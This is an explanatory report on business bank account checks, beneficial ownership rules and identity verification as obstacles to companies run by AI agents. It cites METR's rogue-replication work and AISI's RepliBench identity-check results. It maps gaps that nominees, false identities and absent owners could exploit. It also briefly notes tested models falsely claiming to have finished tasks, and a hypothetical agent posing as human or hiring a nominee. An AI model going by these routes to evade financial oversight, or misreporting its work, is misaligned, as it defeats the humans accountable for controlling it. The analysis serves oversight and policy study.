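# Business bank account checks as a barrier to companies run by AI agents

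## How a company gets a bank account, and what an AI-run company is

A bank or other financial firm runs a know-your-business check (KYB) on a company before opening an account for it, and again while serving it. The firm tries to establish that the company exists, who owns and controls it, and what it does. KYB includes a know-your-customer check (KYC), which establishes the identity of an individual who is a director, an owner or a person who may sign for the company. The firm runs both checks to meet its legal duty of customer due diligence (CDD), which requires it to identify the customer, understand its business and monitor the account.

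Governments designed these checks to stop human criminals from laundering money, evading tax and financing terrorism. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, raise a different problem. If an agent makes all of a company's decisions, the bank may be the only outsider that ever asks which human is in charge.

A company can exist without a bank account, but it can do very little. Customers expect to pay invoices into an account in the company's name. Wages and payroll taxes go out by bank transfer. A payment processor, the firm that lets a business take cards, needs somewhere to send the money, and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, normally bill a card or an account. Cryptocurrency can replace some of this, because whoever holds the keys to a wallet controls its money without an identity check. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper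 on agents that pay for their own upkeep, relies on cryptocurrency because agents have no identity as natural persons and so would struggle to use ordinary banks. Such an agent can buy computing power only from sellers who accept digital currency, while a company with a bank account can buy from nearly anyone.

### Who imposes the checks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the international standards. It publishes recommendations, and its members review one another's compliance. It cannot pass laws or fine banks, but it keeps public lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with those countries.

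Countries adopt the standards through national law. In the United States the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes the detailed rules under it. FinCEN published its Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule in May 2016 and gave firms two years to comply. According to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, the aim is to prevent criminals and terrorists from hiding behind companies. The rule covers banks, mutual funds, securities brokers and some firms in the futures and commodities trade. A fintech company without a banking licence usually offers accounts through a partner bank, which holds the deposits and carries the legal duties.

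Each bank then writes its own programme. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) list the minimum contents: internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer, staff training, and procedures for understanding customers and monitoring them over time. Those procedures must be "risk-based", meaning the bank puts more effort into customers it considers more dangerous. The bank largely decides which customers those are.

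Bits about Money, a newsletter whose author once worked for the payments company Stripe, describes the Bank Secrecy Act as regulating process rather than outcome. The act mostly leaves specific steps open and requires a bank to write down a programme and follow it. For example, whether a business owner must visit a branch to open an account depends on the bank's written policy and on whether its regulator is satisfied with the other controls, though many people believe the law requires a visit. In 2016, Stripe Atlas, a service for founders, was helping entrepreneurs from many countries open US accounts without a branch visit, with a bank whose existing policies allowed it.

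The newsletter also argues that the system is meant to reduce crime statistically, as speed limits reduce road deaths without stopping every fast driver, and was never meant to give banks good knowledge of their customers. On this account, regulators care much more about whether a bank's programme is adequate than about any one customer who gets past the checks. This is one informed writer's reading. If it is right, a system that tolerates some failures among millions of human customers may be working as intended and still admit a few unwanted AI-run companies.

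### One application, from the papers to the decision

Suppose two people in Ohio form a limited liability company to sell appointment software to dental clinics, and one of them applies for a bank account. The order of the steps varies by bank, and an online form may run several at once.

The bank starts with the document that the founders filed with the state to create the company. Staff or software can compare it with the state's public register to confirm that the company exists and is in good standing. This check may reveal little about the people behind the company, since many states do not require founders to list the owners in the filing.

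The company next gets a tax number, called an Employer Identification Number, from the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. On the application, the founders name a "responsible party", who has to be an individual. So they have already given one authority a person's name by the time they reach the bank.

The operating agreement is a private contract between the owners of a limited liability company. It sets out each owner's share, who manages the business and who may legally bind it. Banks ask for it because the state register often lacks this information. But the founders write the agreement themselves, and no public office checks whether they follow it.

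The bank also collects the name, date of birth, address and government identification number of each person it has to identify, and it commonly asks for a driving licence or passport with a photograph. For a company's owners, FinCEN lets the bank accept a photocopy if the owner does not appear in person. It also lets the bank verify an owner's identity without documents, for example by comparing the details with other sources.

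The applicant then declares who owns and controls the company. A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if its papers name someone else. Under the US rule, the company must name each individual who owns 25% or more of it and one control person, an individual with significant responsibility for managing it. The declaration therefore lists between one and five people. If the owner is another company, the bank needs to know which individuals are behind that company, so the declaration should always identify human beings.

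The information about owners comes from whoever opens the account, and that person need not be an owner. FinCEN allows the bank to rely on the applicant's declaration, without investigating the ownership structure itself, unless the bank knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the declaration. The bank therefore verifies that the two founders are real people with the identities they gave, but largely takes the applicant's word that they are the owners.

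The bank will also ask what the account is for. The Ohio founders might write that they expect to receive $40,000 a month in card payments from US clinics, and to pay two salaries and a cloud hosting bill. The bank keeps the answer as an expected-activity profile, a record of the turnover, payment types and countries it should expect to see. The profile is only the applicant's forecast, and it becomes useful later, when the bank can compare it with real payments.

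Sanctions screening software runs in the background, comparing the names of the company and its people with government lists of individuals and organisations with whom business is illegal. Common names produce false matches, which an analyst has to clear by checking birth dates or addresses. Screening can find a listed person, but it doesn't help if the name belongs to someone with a clean record or is invented.

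The bank uses this information to produce a risk score, typically based on the industry, the countries involved, the size of the expected payments and the complexity of the ownership. There is no standard formula. Bits about Money observes that banks tend to draw the lines between risk levels where their sales departments already divide small customers from large ones, which is convenient to administer. A two-person software company with domestic customers would probably be rated low-risk and face the lightest checks.

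The bank then approves the application, refuses it, or refers it to an analyst, who might phone the founders, ask for a contract with a clinic, or look at the company's website. The bank must also have procedures for when it cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who the owners are. Refusing or closing an account because the bank considers the customer risky is called debanking, and it also happens to many honest businesses.

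A bank that notices something wrong, during the application or years later, may have to file a suspicious activity report. This confidential report to FinCEN describes the conduct, names the people involved as far as the bank knows them, and explains why the conduct looked suspicious. The bank does not need proof of a crime to file, and the law forbids it to tell the customer about the report. Filing does not by itself freeze the money or close the account, so a company can keep trading normally while reports about it accumulate.

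The founders' answers can also help prosecutors later, even if the bank doesn't catch a lie. Lying to a bank can be a serious crime, and banks keep good records. FinCEN requires them to hold the identifying information for five years after the account closes. Bits about Money points out that prosecutors often find the lie easier to prove than the fraud or trafficking behind it. The threat of prison may well deter a human who signs for an AI agent, but it isn't obvious how it would deter the agent.

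### An agent as a tool and an agent in control

The dental software company might use an AI agent to send invoices, answer customers and pay suppliers. Financial firms have begun to build products for such agents. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that lets agents move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). An agent with such an account could make thousands of payments a day and still be a tool, because how much work it does is a poor guide to who is in charge.

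A better test of control is who can change the agent's instructions, stop a payment the agent is about to make, and replace the signatory, the person whose authority the bank recognises. If the Ohio founders can do all three, they control the company, even if they spend most of the week away from it. If no human can, the agent controls it. From here on, an "AI-controlled company" means one in which an AI agent makes the decisions and no human directs the agent or could readily stop it.

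The word "readily" matters because a founder may keep the legal right to dismiss the agent but find it hard to use. The founder may have lost the passwords, or may understand the business so little that stopping one payment would mean shutting everything down. Such a right becomes harder to exercise the longer it goes unused. There is no sharp point at which the agent stops being a tool and starts controlling the company, and the three questions can have different answers in the same company. An owner might be able to ring the bank and block a transfer but not know how to change the agent's goals.

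None of this has to appear in the application. The registration papers, the tax number, the founders' passports and the forecast of $40,000 a month could be the same whether the founders run the company themselves or have handed it over entirely to AI agents.

Delaware, where many US companies register, is considering a law that would create a legal form for companies run by AI agents, called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). As Stan (2026) describes it in *Delaware AIC*, an AI agent would get a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a regulatory sandbox, which is a trial supervised by the authorities. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to the state's governor on October 26, 2026 to request documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).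 The law had not yet passed on November 19, when Quinn (2026) explained it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Even if it passes, an AIC that wants a bank account would still fall under federal rules, which currently require the bank to identify at least one human being.

### Why AI safety researchers care

An AI agent that has escaped its developer's control needs computing power to keep running, and someone has to pay for it. A company with a bank account could rent that power like any other customer, so the checks banks make on companies are one possible obstacle. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, described the wider danger in its rogue replication threat model of November 2024, which concerns AI systems able to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need" to operate independently of humans.

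METR has since changed its view of how near this is. In November 2025 it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. Its deliberately aggressive projection was that this task length would reach about 13 hours by April 2026. METR thought rogue replication very unlikely even at that level, because agents did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and a rogue agent would have to keep operating while people, including law enforcement and fraud prevention teams, tried to find it. That judgement covered a six-month period that has now ended.

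For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected the robustness to increase substantially within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents were markedly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling an adversary than at engineering. METR also knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

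These findings bear on company accounts only indirectly. A rogue deployment inside an AI developer could run on the developer's own machines and would need no bank. An agent outside the developer would need to cover its own expenses. Dealing with a suspicious compliance analyst takes the same skills that METR found agents were weak in in early 2026. METR has since held a second exercise, for August to October 2026, so the earlier results already describe an older generation of models.

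### Five ways a company could come to be run by an agent

An agent could end up running a company by escaping, but this is probably not the most common way. A human may also hand the company over willingly. What a bank could notice depends on how the agent came to run the company, and there are five main arrangements.

The simplest involves an *absent owner*, a real and willing person who leaves every decision to an AI agent and does not supervise it. Suppose that one of the Ohio founders buys out the other, gives an agent the passwords and stops checking on the business. The founder's passport and claim to own the company are both genuine. The claim to be the control person is weaker, because FinCEN expects a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation is run, and an owner who has not looked at the business for a year fits that description badly. The owner could still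 step in, at least for a while, so the company may not be AI-controlled in the strict sense, though it gets closer the longer the neglect lasts.

A *nominee* is also a real person, but is listed as owner or director on behalf of someone or something else. Criminals have long used nominees to hide human owners, and a nominee could stand in for an AI agent in the same way. The nominee shows a genuine passport but makes a false statement about who owns or controls the company. FinCEN does not accept a nominee as a company's owner, but it makes the company responsible for naming the true one. A bank with no reason to doubt the nominee's statement may accept it.

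With a *false identity*, nobody has agreed to act as the company's owner. The named owner is either invented or a real person whose details were stolen and who has never heard of the company. Identity checks exist to stop this, and for some time AI systems seem to have had difficulty passing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, listed passing identity verification among the few areas where models still fell short of being able to replicate on their own. The survey dates from August 2025, so this finding may be out of date.

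An *existing company whose control changes after opening* passed its checks honestly while humans ran it, and came under an agent's control later. Skyfall, an AI start-up, has publicly announced a plan of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), it intends to buy a company and give an AI real authority over it, aiming to double its revenue. A purchase changes the owner, which a bank could discover. If the old owner stays and hands the decisions to an agent, the ownership declaration remains true. Either way, banks do not have to refresh ownership information at routine reviews. Since February 2026 they may also skip the ownership check when an existing customer opens another account, unless they know of facts that cast doubt on the old information or their own risk procedures call for a new check.

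Last, there may be a *company with no owner at all*. The sole owner might die without heirs while the agent carries on trading, or the company might have a legal form without owners, such as a non-profit corporation. The ownership part of the US rule allows a company to list nobody, since many ordinary companies have no individual with a large enough share. But the control part still requires the company to name an individual who manages it. If no such person exists, the applicant must either go without the account or supply a nominee or a false identity.

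## Identity checks on directors, owners and signatories

A company must give the bank a person's name even if no human runs it. How much of an obstacle this is depends on how the bank checks that the name belongs to a real person and that this person is the one applying.

In the United States, the Customer Identification Program (CIP) rule sets the minimum identity checks. The rule implements section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 counter-terrorism law, and covers banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements*.

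### What a US bank collects and how it verifies it

The current federal rule, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR), requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before it opens an account. For a US person, the number is a taxpayer identification number. Most individuals use their Social Security number, and a proposal would bar the use of other taxpayer numbers instead. Someone from abroad may give the number of a passport or other government photo ID. A company's address must be a physical location, such as its principal place of business.

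The bank then has to verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can use documents, which for a company may include certified articles of incorporation or a business licence. It can also use non-documentary methods, such as contacting the customer, comparing the customer's information with a credit agency's records or a public database, or asking another bank for a reference. The bank chooses the mix, but it has to set out in its written programme when staff use each method and what they do if a customer never appears in person.

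The bank has to verify identity only as far as is reasonable and practicable. It may finish within a reasonable time after opening the account, so a company can use its account while the bank is still checking. The bank's programme should set the terms for that period and describe when the bank will close the account if it cannot verify the customer. A bank may also rely on a check by another federally regulated institution that serves the same customer, provided that institution certifies each year that it has an anti-money-laundering programme and will do the checks.

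### The company and the people behind it

The CIP rule applies to the bank's customer, which for a business account is the company. For the Ohio software company, the bank could satisfy the rule with the company's name, address and tax number and the document the founders filed with the state, without seeing either founder's passport. The rule extends to individuals with authority over the account, including signatories, only if the bank cannot verify the company by the usual methods, and even then the purpose is to verify the company's identity.

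The founders' passports matter because the separate CDD rule requires the bank to identify the company's owners and control person. Together, the two rules still do not cover everyone who operates an account, such as a bookkeeper who can send payments but owns no shares and does not manage the company. Many banks identify every signatory anyway under their own policies.

A company run by an AI agent may be genuine, with a valid registration and tax number, so a check on the company should find nothing wrong. A check on its people covers those who hold a formal position, and an agent that uses the bookkeeper's password holds none. Neither rule requires the bank to find out who or what is giving instructions through a login from day to day.

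### Remote checks and checks in person

Most people who open an account online now go through a similar remote identity check. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software looks for signs that it is not genuine. The applicant then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the document. A liveness test tries to confirm that the camera is pointing at a living person, not a picture or recording.

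The UK government's app for proving identity, GOV.UK One Login, checks that the document is real, that the user is a real person, and that the user is the person in the document, according to the official guide, *Proving your identity with the GOV.UK One Login app* (2025). With a passport, the user takes a photo of it, holds the phone against it so that the app can read the chip inside, and then scans their face. The process is the same with a UK driving licence, except that there is no chip to read.

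People who live in the UK but lack a suitable document may be able to verify their identity another way. *Verify your identity for Companies House*, the page where company directors start the process, offers some of them security questions, for which they need bank details and a National Insurance number (the number used for UK tax and benefits). These questions test the applicant's knowledge rather than their appearance.

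In the UK, a director can instead prove their identity in person by taking an original document to a Post Office, where staff photograph the director and scan the document. The result usually arrives by email within a day, according to *How to prove your identity for Companies House at the Post Office*.

Forged documents and synthetic faces weaken remote checks, because the bank sees only images of the document and the person. In-person checks are harder to fake, and some proposals for detecting AI-run companies would require a human founder to appear in person. However, an AI agent could send a person working for it to a Post Office for the check.

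### Mandatory checks on UK directors

A US bank checks the people behind a company when the company applies for an account. The UK now also checks them through Companies House, its public register of companies, whether or not the company has a bank account. For a long time, Companies House had no power to verify the information it received. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions that the register listed Jesus Christ and Darth Vader as directors.

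Identity verification became mandatory on 18 November 2025 for company directors and "people with significant control", the UK's term for those who own or control a company. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), such a person may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without formally owning anything. One of its examples is a relative who has stopped running the family firm but still approves major decisions.

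Existing companies had a year to comply. The deadline for most people depended on the company's confirmation statement, an annual filing confirming that its details on the register are up to date. The table follows Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from the law firm Harrison Drury's *Six months into Companies House identity verification process*.

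| Role | When the person must verify |
|---|---|
| Director of a new company | Before the company can register |
| New director of an existing company | Before appointment |
| New person with significant control | Within 14 days |
| Existing director | With the confirmation statement due between 18 November 2025 and 17 November 2026 |
| Existing person with significant control who is also a director | Within 14 days of the date the confirmation statement is due |
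| Existing person with significant control who is not a director | Within 14 days of the first day of their birth month |

Take-up was slow at first. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told Companies House of their verified identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption obtained figures showing that Companies House had sent 983,000 non-compliance letters by May, when it listed about 5.5 million companies.

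On 11 November, a week before the transition ended, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). If the register is still about the same size, roughly 650,000 companies had not complied. The 12 million in Salvador's title counts appointments, so a person who directs five companies appears five times. Companies House had estimated in *Making identity verification simple secure and trusted* (2025) that 6 to 7 million people would need to verify.

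The process has improved the register's data. Companies House has made more than 75,000 corrections to personal details and found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. But most directors are honest, and high take-up among them is little evidence of how well the check stops anyone else. Spotlight on Corruption similarly argues that the real challenge is to find and punish the smaller number of bad actors.

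Penalties have been light so far. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs, in the first prosecutions over identity verification by the Insolvency Service, a government agency that investigates company misconduct. According to the agency's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), one director had signed accounts and joined in board decisions while unverified, and completed the check about nine months late. Another had verified his own identity but let her continue acting as a director. Fines of this size would be a minor expense for a profitable company, whoever ran it. The rule that a new company cannot register until its directors have verified their identities is probably a bigger obstacle, because it applies before the company exists.

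The scheme also has gaps. Spotlight on Corruption noted in June that the government had given no timetable for including limited partnerships, or companies that act as directors of other companies. Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* reports that, under the government's plan, a separate check on the people who file documents at the register will not start before November 2027. Until then, an AI agent could prepare and send a company's filings without anyone verifying the sender, although the directors named in them would still need to verify their identities.

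### What a passed check proves

When a person passes a check with a document and a face scan, the bank or register has good evidence that a person with that name exists, that the document matches the person, and that someone who looks like the photograph was present during the check. The strength of this evidence depends on the method.

Companies House expects most people to verify their identity only once. Each person receives a personal code and submits it for every company in which they have a role. A director who scans their face in January could therefore join another company's board in December by supplying the code. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* notes that later regulations may set out when a person has to verify again.

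An identity check does not test whether the person understands the company, makes its decisions, or will still be making them next month. If one of the Ohio founders passes the check on Monday and gives an AI agent full control of the business on Friday, the record of the check is still correct and the bank has no reason to repeat it.

An *absent owner* passes the identity check easily, because the owner is real, willing and using their own passport. Asking for better documents or a visit to a branch would make no difference. The check is still of some use because it identifies a person to contact. If the agent starts sending strange payments, the bank can try to call the owner, who may be able to stop it if they answer and still have the passwords. The police would also know whom to question.

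A *nominee* passes too, because the name and face are genuine and an identity check does not examine who owns or controls the company. In a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2022), the MP Alison Thewliss described a "File on 4" programme about recruiters who found people through Facebook groups and paid them to be nominee directors. She asked whether the bill then before Parliament, which later introduced identity verification, needed to do more about such directors. Companies House now warns people not to sell or give away their identity so that others can run a company, because criminals can take out loans in their name and leave them legally responsible.

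Verification makes nominees somewhat harder to use. A nominee has to take part in person or on camera. The personal code also links all of that person's UK companies, so an investigator should find it easier to notice someone who directs two hundred unrelated businesses. An AI agent would also have to find a willing human and keep them willing, and that person could take the money, lose their nerve or go to the police. But if the nominee fronts only one company and keeps quiet, the identity check is unlikely to raise suspicion.

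False identities have been common on the UK register. Between March 2024 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption, Companies House took down 73,000 incorporation documents and about 260,000 addresses (145,000 of registered offices and 115,000 of company officers) because it suspected that people had used them without consent. A check that compares a live face with a genuine document should stop many applicants who have only someone else's name and address. An AI agent would need a human accomplice or an inattentive owner to get a company with a bank account, unless it can pass this check by itself.

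### How AI models have done on a simulated check

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure this in April 2025 with *RepliBench*. This set of 20 evaluations covers the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet and keep going without human help. In one evaluation, "Pass KYC Check", a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity document that would fool a simple identity check. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible, so no real bank was involved.

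All seven models failed the identity check completely, and the documents they produced were often crude. The same models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and the best of them had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

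There are two reasons not to rely heavily on that result. Across RepliBench, models sometimes refused a task after noticing it was a simulation, or claimed to have finished without doing anything, so some failures may have reflected unwillingness more than inability. Image generators had also improved between the test and its publication, and AISI said at the time that it expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check.

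AISI's later results do not include a separate score for identity checks, although it listed them among the skills that RepliBench covers. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave combined scores for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages of replication, which include obtaining money and computing power. AISI cautioned that the tasks are simplified and that a model which passes one might still fail at the real task.

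As of late October 2026, AISI's *Blog* lists no later post devoted to RepliBench, so the complete failure of April 2025 is still the institute's latest published result for the identity check alone. The models tested are now several generations old. Current models would very likely make more convincing images, but a commercial identity check may be much harder to pass than AISI's simple one. The published results don't show which difference matters more.

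## Beneficial ownership and the legal test of control

Beneficial ownership rules determine which people a company must name when it opens an account, and therefore whose identity the bank checks. They come closer than any other account-opening check to a test of who is in charge of the company.

### The US test

eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* currently defines beneficial owners in two parts. The ownership part covers every individual who holds 25% or more of the company's equity, directly or through other companies. The control part covers one individual responsible for managing the company, such as a chief executive, a treasurer or the managing member of a limited liability company. The same person can qualify under both parts.

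Indirect ownership is calculated by multiplying the stakes at each level. Suppose a holding company owns half of the company applying for an account, and Ann owns 60% of the holding company and Ben 40%. Ann's share of the applicant is 60% of 50%, or 30%, so the applicant must name her. Ben's share is 40% of 50%, or 20%, so the applicant can leave him out.

If someone owns part of the applicant through several companies, the applicant adds those stakes together. FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* include an example with the same structure, in which three people own equal shares of a second holding company that owns the other half of the applicant. If Ben were one of the three, he would gain another 16⅔%, for a total of 36⅔%, and the applicant would have to name him. The other two would each have 16⅔%, which is below the threshold.

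Companies can have ordinary reasons for listing no owners, so an empty ownership section alone gives a bank little reason to be suspicious. If five people own 20% each, the company names only its control person. A nonprofit corporation also has to name only a control person. If a stock-market-listed company holds the shares, nobody needs to look for individuals behind that holding. If a trust holds 25% or more, the applicant names the trustee, who manages the trust's property, and not the people who benefit from it.

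The control part is narrower than it sounds. A company with a chief executive and a treasurer may name either. If the chief executive always follows the wishes of an uncle who has no shares and no post, the company can still truthfully name the chief executive and leave the uncle off the form.

### How far the bank may rely on the declaration

The person opening the account certifies the declaration to the best of their knowledge, and the bank may normally rely on it to identify the owners. In the example, the bank has to verify Ann's identity but doesn't have to see the holding company's share register. If the applicant swapped Ann's and Ben's percentages, Ben would pass the identity check and the bank would record him as the owner instead of Ann.

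A bank can be stricter and ask about people who own less than 25%, or about more than one manager. FinCEN notes that a lower threshold may not reduce the risk a particular customer poses, and that the bank might do better to monitor the account more closely or collect other information, such as expected account activity.

Federal examiners assess a bank's written procedures and its overall compliance with these rules, according to *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, guidance from the FFIEC, the council that coordinates US bank supervisors. A bank can do well in the examination and still hold some false declarations, because the rules let it rely on them.

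### The UK and EU tests

*Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) summarises the international standard, set by the FATF, as a sequence of steps. The bank first looks for anyone with 25% of the shares. If it finds nobody, or doubts the answer, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that also fails, it names a senior manager. The US rule has no second step, and it requires the company to name a control person even when it has already named its owners.

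Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, which UK banks apply, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns or controls more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who exercises ultimate control over its management. The US threshold is 25% or more, so if four partners own exactly a quarter each, a US company must name all four, but in the UK none of them would qualify through their shares alone. The regulations also bar a UK bank from relying only on the Companies House register. If the bank has exhausted every means of finding an owner, it must take reasonable steps to verify the senior person who manages the company, and record what it tried.

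The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, due to apply from July 10, 2027, sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more, and the European Commission may lower it for riskier types of company. The bank must also look for control by other means, such as veto rights, family ties or a nominee arrangement, even if it has already found an owner with enough shares. The rich uncle would therefore count as a beneficial owner in the EU, and probably in the UK, if he really controlled the company.

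The EU regulation also treats chains of companies differently. If Ann and Ben's holding company bought enough shares to own 60% of the applicant, Ben's indirect share would rise to only 24%, so a US company could still leave him out. In the EU he would count as a beneficial owner, because he owns 40% of a company that controls the applicant.

If an EU bank finds no beneficial owner, it must record that fact and identify all the company's senior managing officials. It does not record these officials as beneficial owners.

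| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | 25% or more | More than 25% | 25% or more, with a lower threshold possible for riskier companies |
| Control without shares | One individual with management responsibility, in every case | Anyone with ultimate control over management | Anyone with control by other means |
| If the bank finds no owner | The control person alone | The senior person who manages the company | All senior managing officials, and a record that the bank found no owner |

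### US policy since 2025

For a little over a year, most US companies also had to declare their owners to the government. The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021, to expose the people behind anonymous shell companies. Reporting to FinCEN began on January 1, 2024, and covered tens of millions of businesses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The register's control test was wider than the one banks use, because a company had to report everyone who exercised substantial control over it.

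In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. On August 11, 2026, it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information that US persons had already reported. Only some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the US still have to report, and only about their foreign owners.

The register also recorded only human beings, so it would not have exposed an AI controller. But investigators, and eventually banks, could have compared its ownership information with the applicant's statement. An AI agent using a nominee would have needed the nominee to make the same false statement to both the government and the bank.

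FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must ask. Before 2026, the rule required a bank to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened another account, though guidance from 2018 let the bank reuse earlier information if the customer confirmed it. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order of February 13, limits the duty to three occasions:

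- The company opens its first account with the bank.
- The bank learns of facts that would reasonably call its existing information into question.
- The bank's own risk-based procedures call for a check. Here the bank may reuse the old information if the customer confirms, in writing or aloud, that it is still correct.

Banks had complained for years that repeat checks were expensive and achieved nothing, particularly for large companies that open several accounts in a day. FinCEN accepted that a repeat check "may generate useful information" but considered the requirement increasingly inconsistent with a risk-based approach.

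The order makes it easier for a bank to miss a sale. Suppose the Ohio founders sell their software company to someone who lets an AI agent run it. Before the order, when the buyer opened another account at the same bank, someone would have had to declare the new owner or falsely confirm the old ones. Now the bank may not ask unless something else prompts it. The order matters less if a founder keeps the shares and gradually hands the decisions to an agent, because a new declaration would probably have listed the same founder in both roles.

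Some banks may keep their old checks anyway. The law firm DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026) points out that the order does not change sanctions law or the duty to report suspicious activity, and a bank may need current ownership information for both. FinCEN can revoke the order, and other regulators might still criticise a bank for relaxing its checks.

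On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed a revised rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes. The proposal would write the February order into the regulation. It would confirm that banks may ask for more information about an owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

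The changes on immigration status and taxpayer numbers implement an executive order by President Trump, and WilmerHale calls them politically controversial. The FDIC (2026), the federal agency that insures bank deposits, welcomed the proposal as helping banks concentrate on the greatest threats. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026), the American Bankers Association strongly supported the February order and plans to comment on the new proposal after studying it.

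None of the three changes concerns AI. They would give banks more information about which humans are behind a company, but no new reason to ask whether those humans make its decisions.

### Applying the tests to an AI agent

All these tests require the beneficial owner to be a human being. The US regulation refers to an "individual". *Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Knobel, 2024) quotes the FATF's definition, which refers to the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. A founder could explain an AI agent's role to the bank, but could not declare the agent as the beneficial owner. The agent has no date of birth, passport or Social Security number, so the company has to enter a human's name, even if that person does nothing.

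Current law doesn't let an AI agent own shares in its own name. In an ordinary company, the shares belong to people or other legal entities, and the ownership part of the test often leads to a real person. If one of the Ohio founders owns the whole company and lets an agent run it, naming that founder as the owner is correct.

The control part is harder to apply. The regulation refers to a person's responsibility, which a founder with the title of managing member has on paper. FinCEN also expects the control person to have access to a range of information about the company's daily operations. An absent owner who still has the passwords could claim that access without ever looking at the business, and the bank would see the same name and title whether or not the owner was involved.

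The UK and EU tests are based more directly on who has control in practice, but they also count only human beings. UK statutory guidance on the company register gives the example of a person whose recommendations the majority shareholders always, or almost always, follow. An agent whose owner approves every proposal without reading it fits this description, except that it is not a person. The company that supplies the agent would not usually count either, since the guidance normally excludes suppliers who deal with a company on commercial terms.

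The wider tests would be more useful against a nominee. If an EU bank discovered that a company's only shareholder took instructions from elsewhere, it would have to ask who gave them. It might never find out that they came from an AI agent, but it would have grounds to doubt the declaration.

### Knobel's argument that beneficial ownership may become obsolete

Knobel is the lead beneficial ownership researcher at the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against tax abuse and financial secrecy. Writing for anti-money-laundering professionals in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Knobel argues that AI may make beneficial ownership "increasingly obsolete". The argument has five steps:

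1. Companies are tools for human aims, and until now a human has been responsible whenever someone abused one.
2. Beneficial ownership rules exist to find that human when the company's papers show someone else, or another company.
3. An AI agent may soon be able to create or buy a company and run it, even though no human asked for a company.
4. No human would then own or control the company in any meaningful way.
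5. The rules would have nobody to find, however well the authorities applied them.

To illustrate the third step, Knobel imagines a person who asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell the shoes to find out whether people like them, so it sets up a company or buys one that is already registered. It might pretend to be human or hire a nominee. In either case, the person who asked for the design might own no part of the business and know nothing about it.

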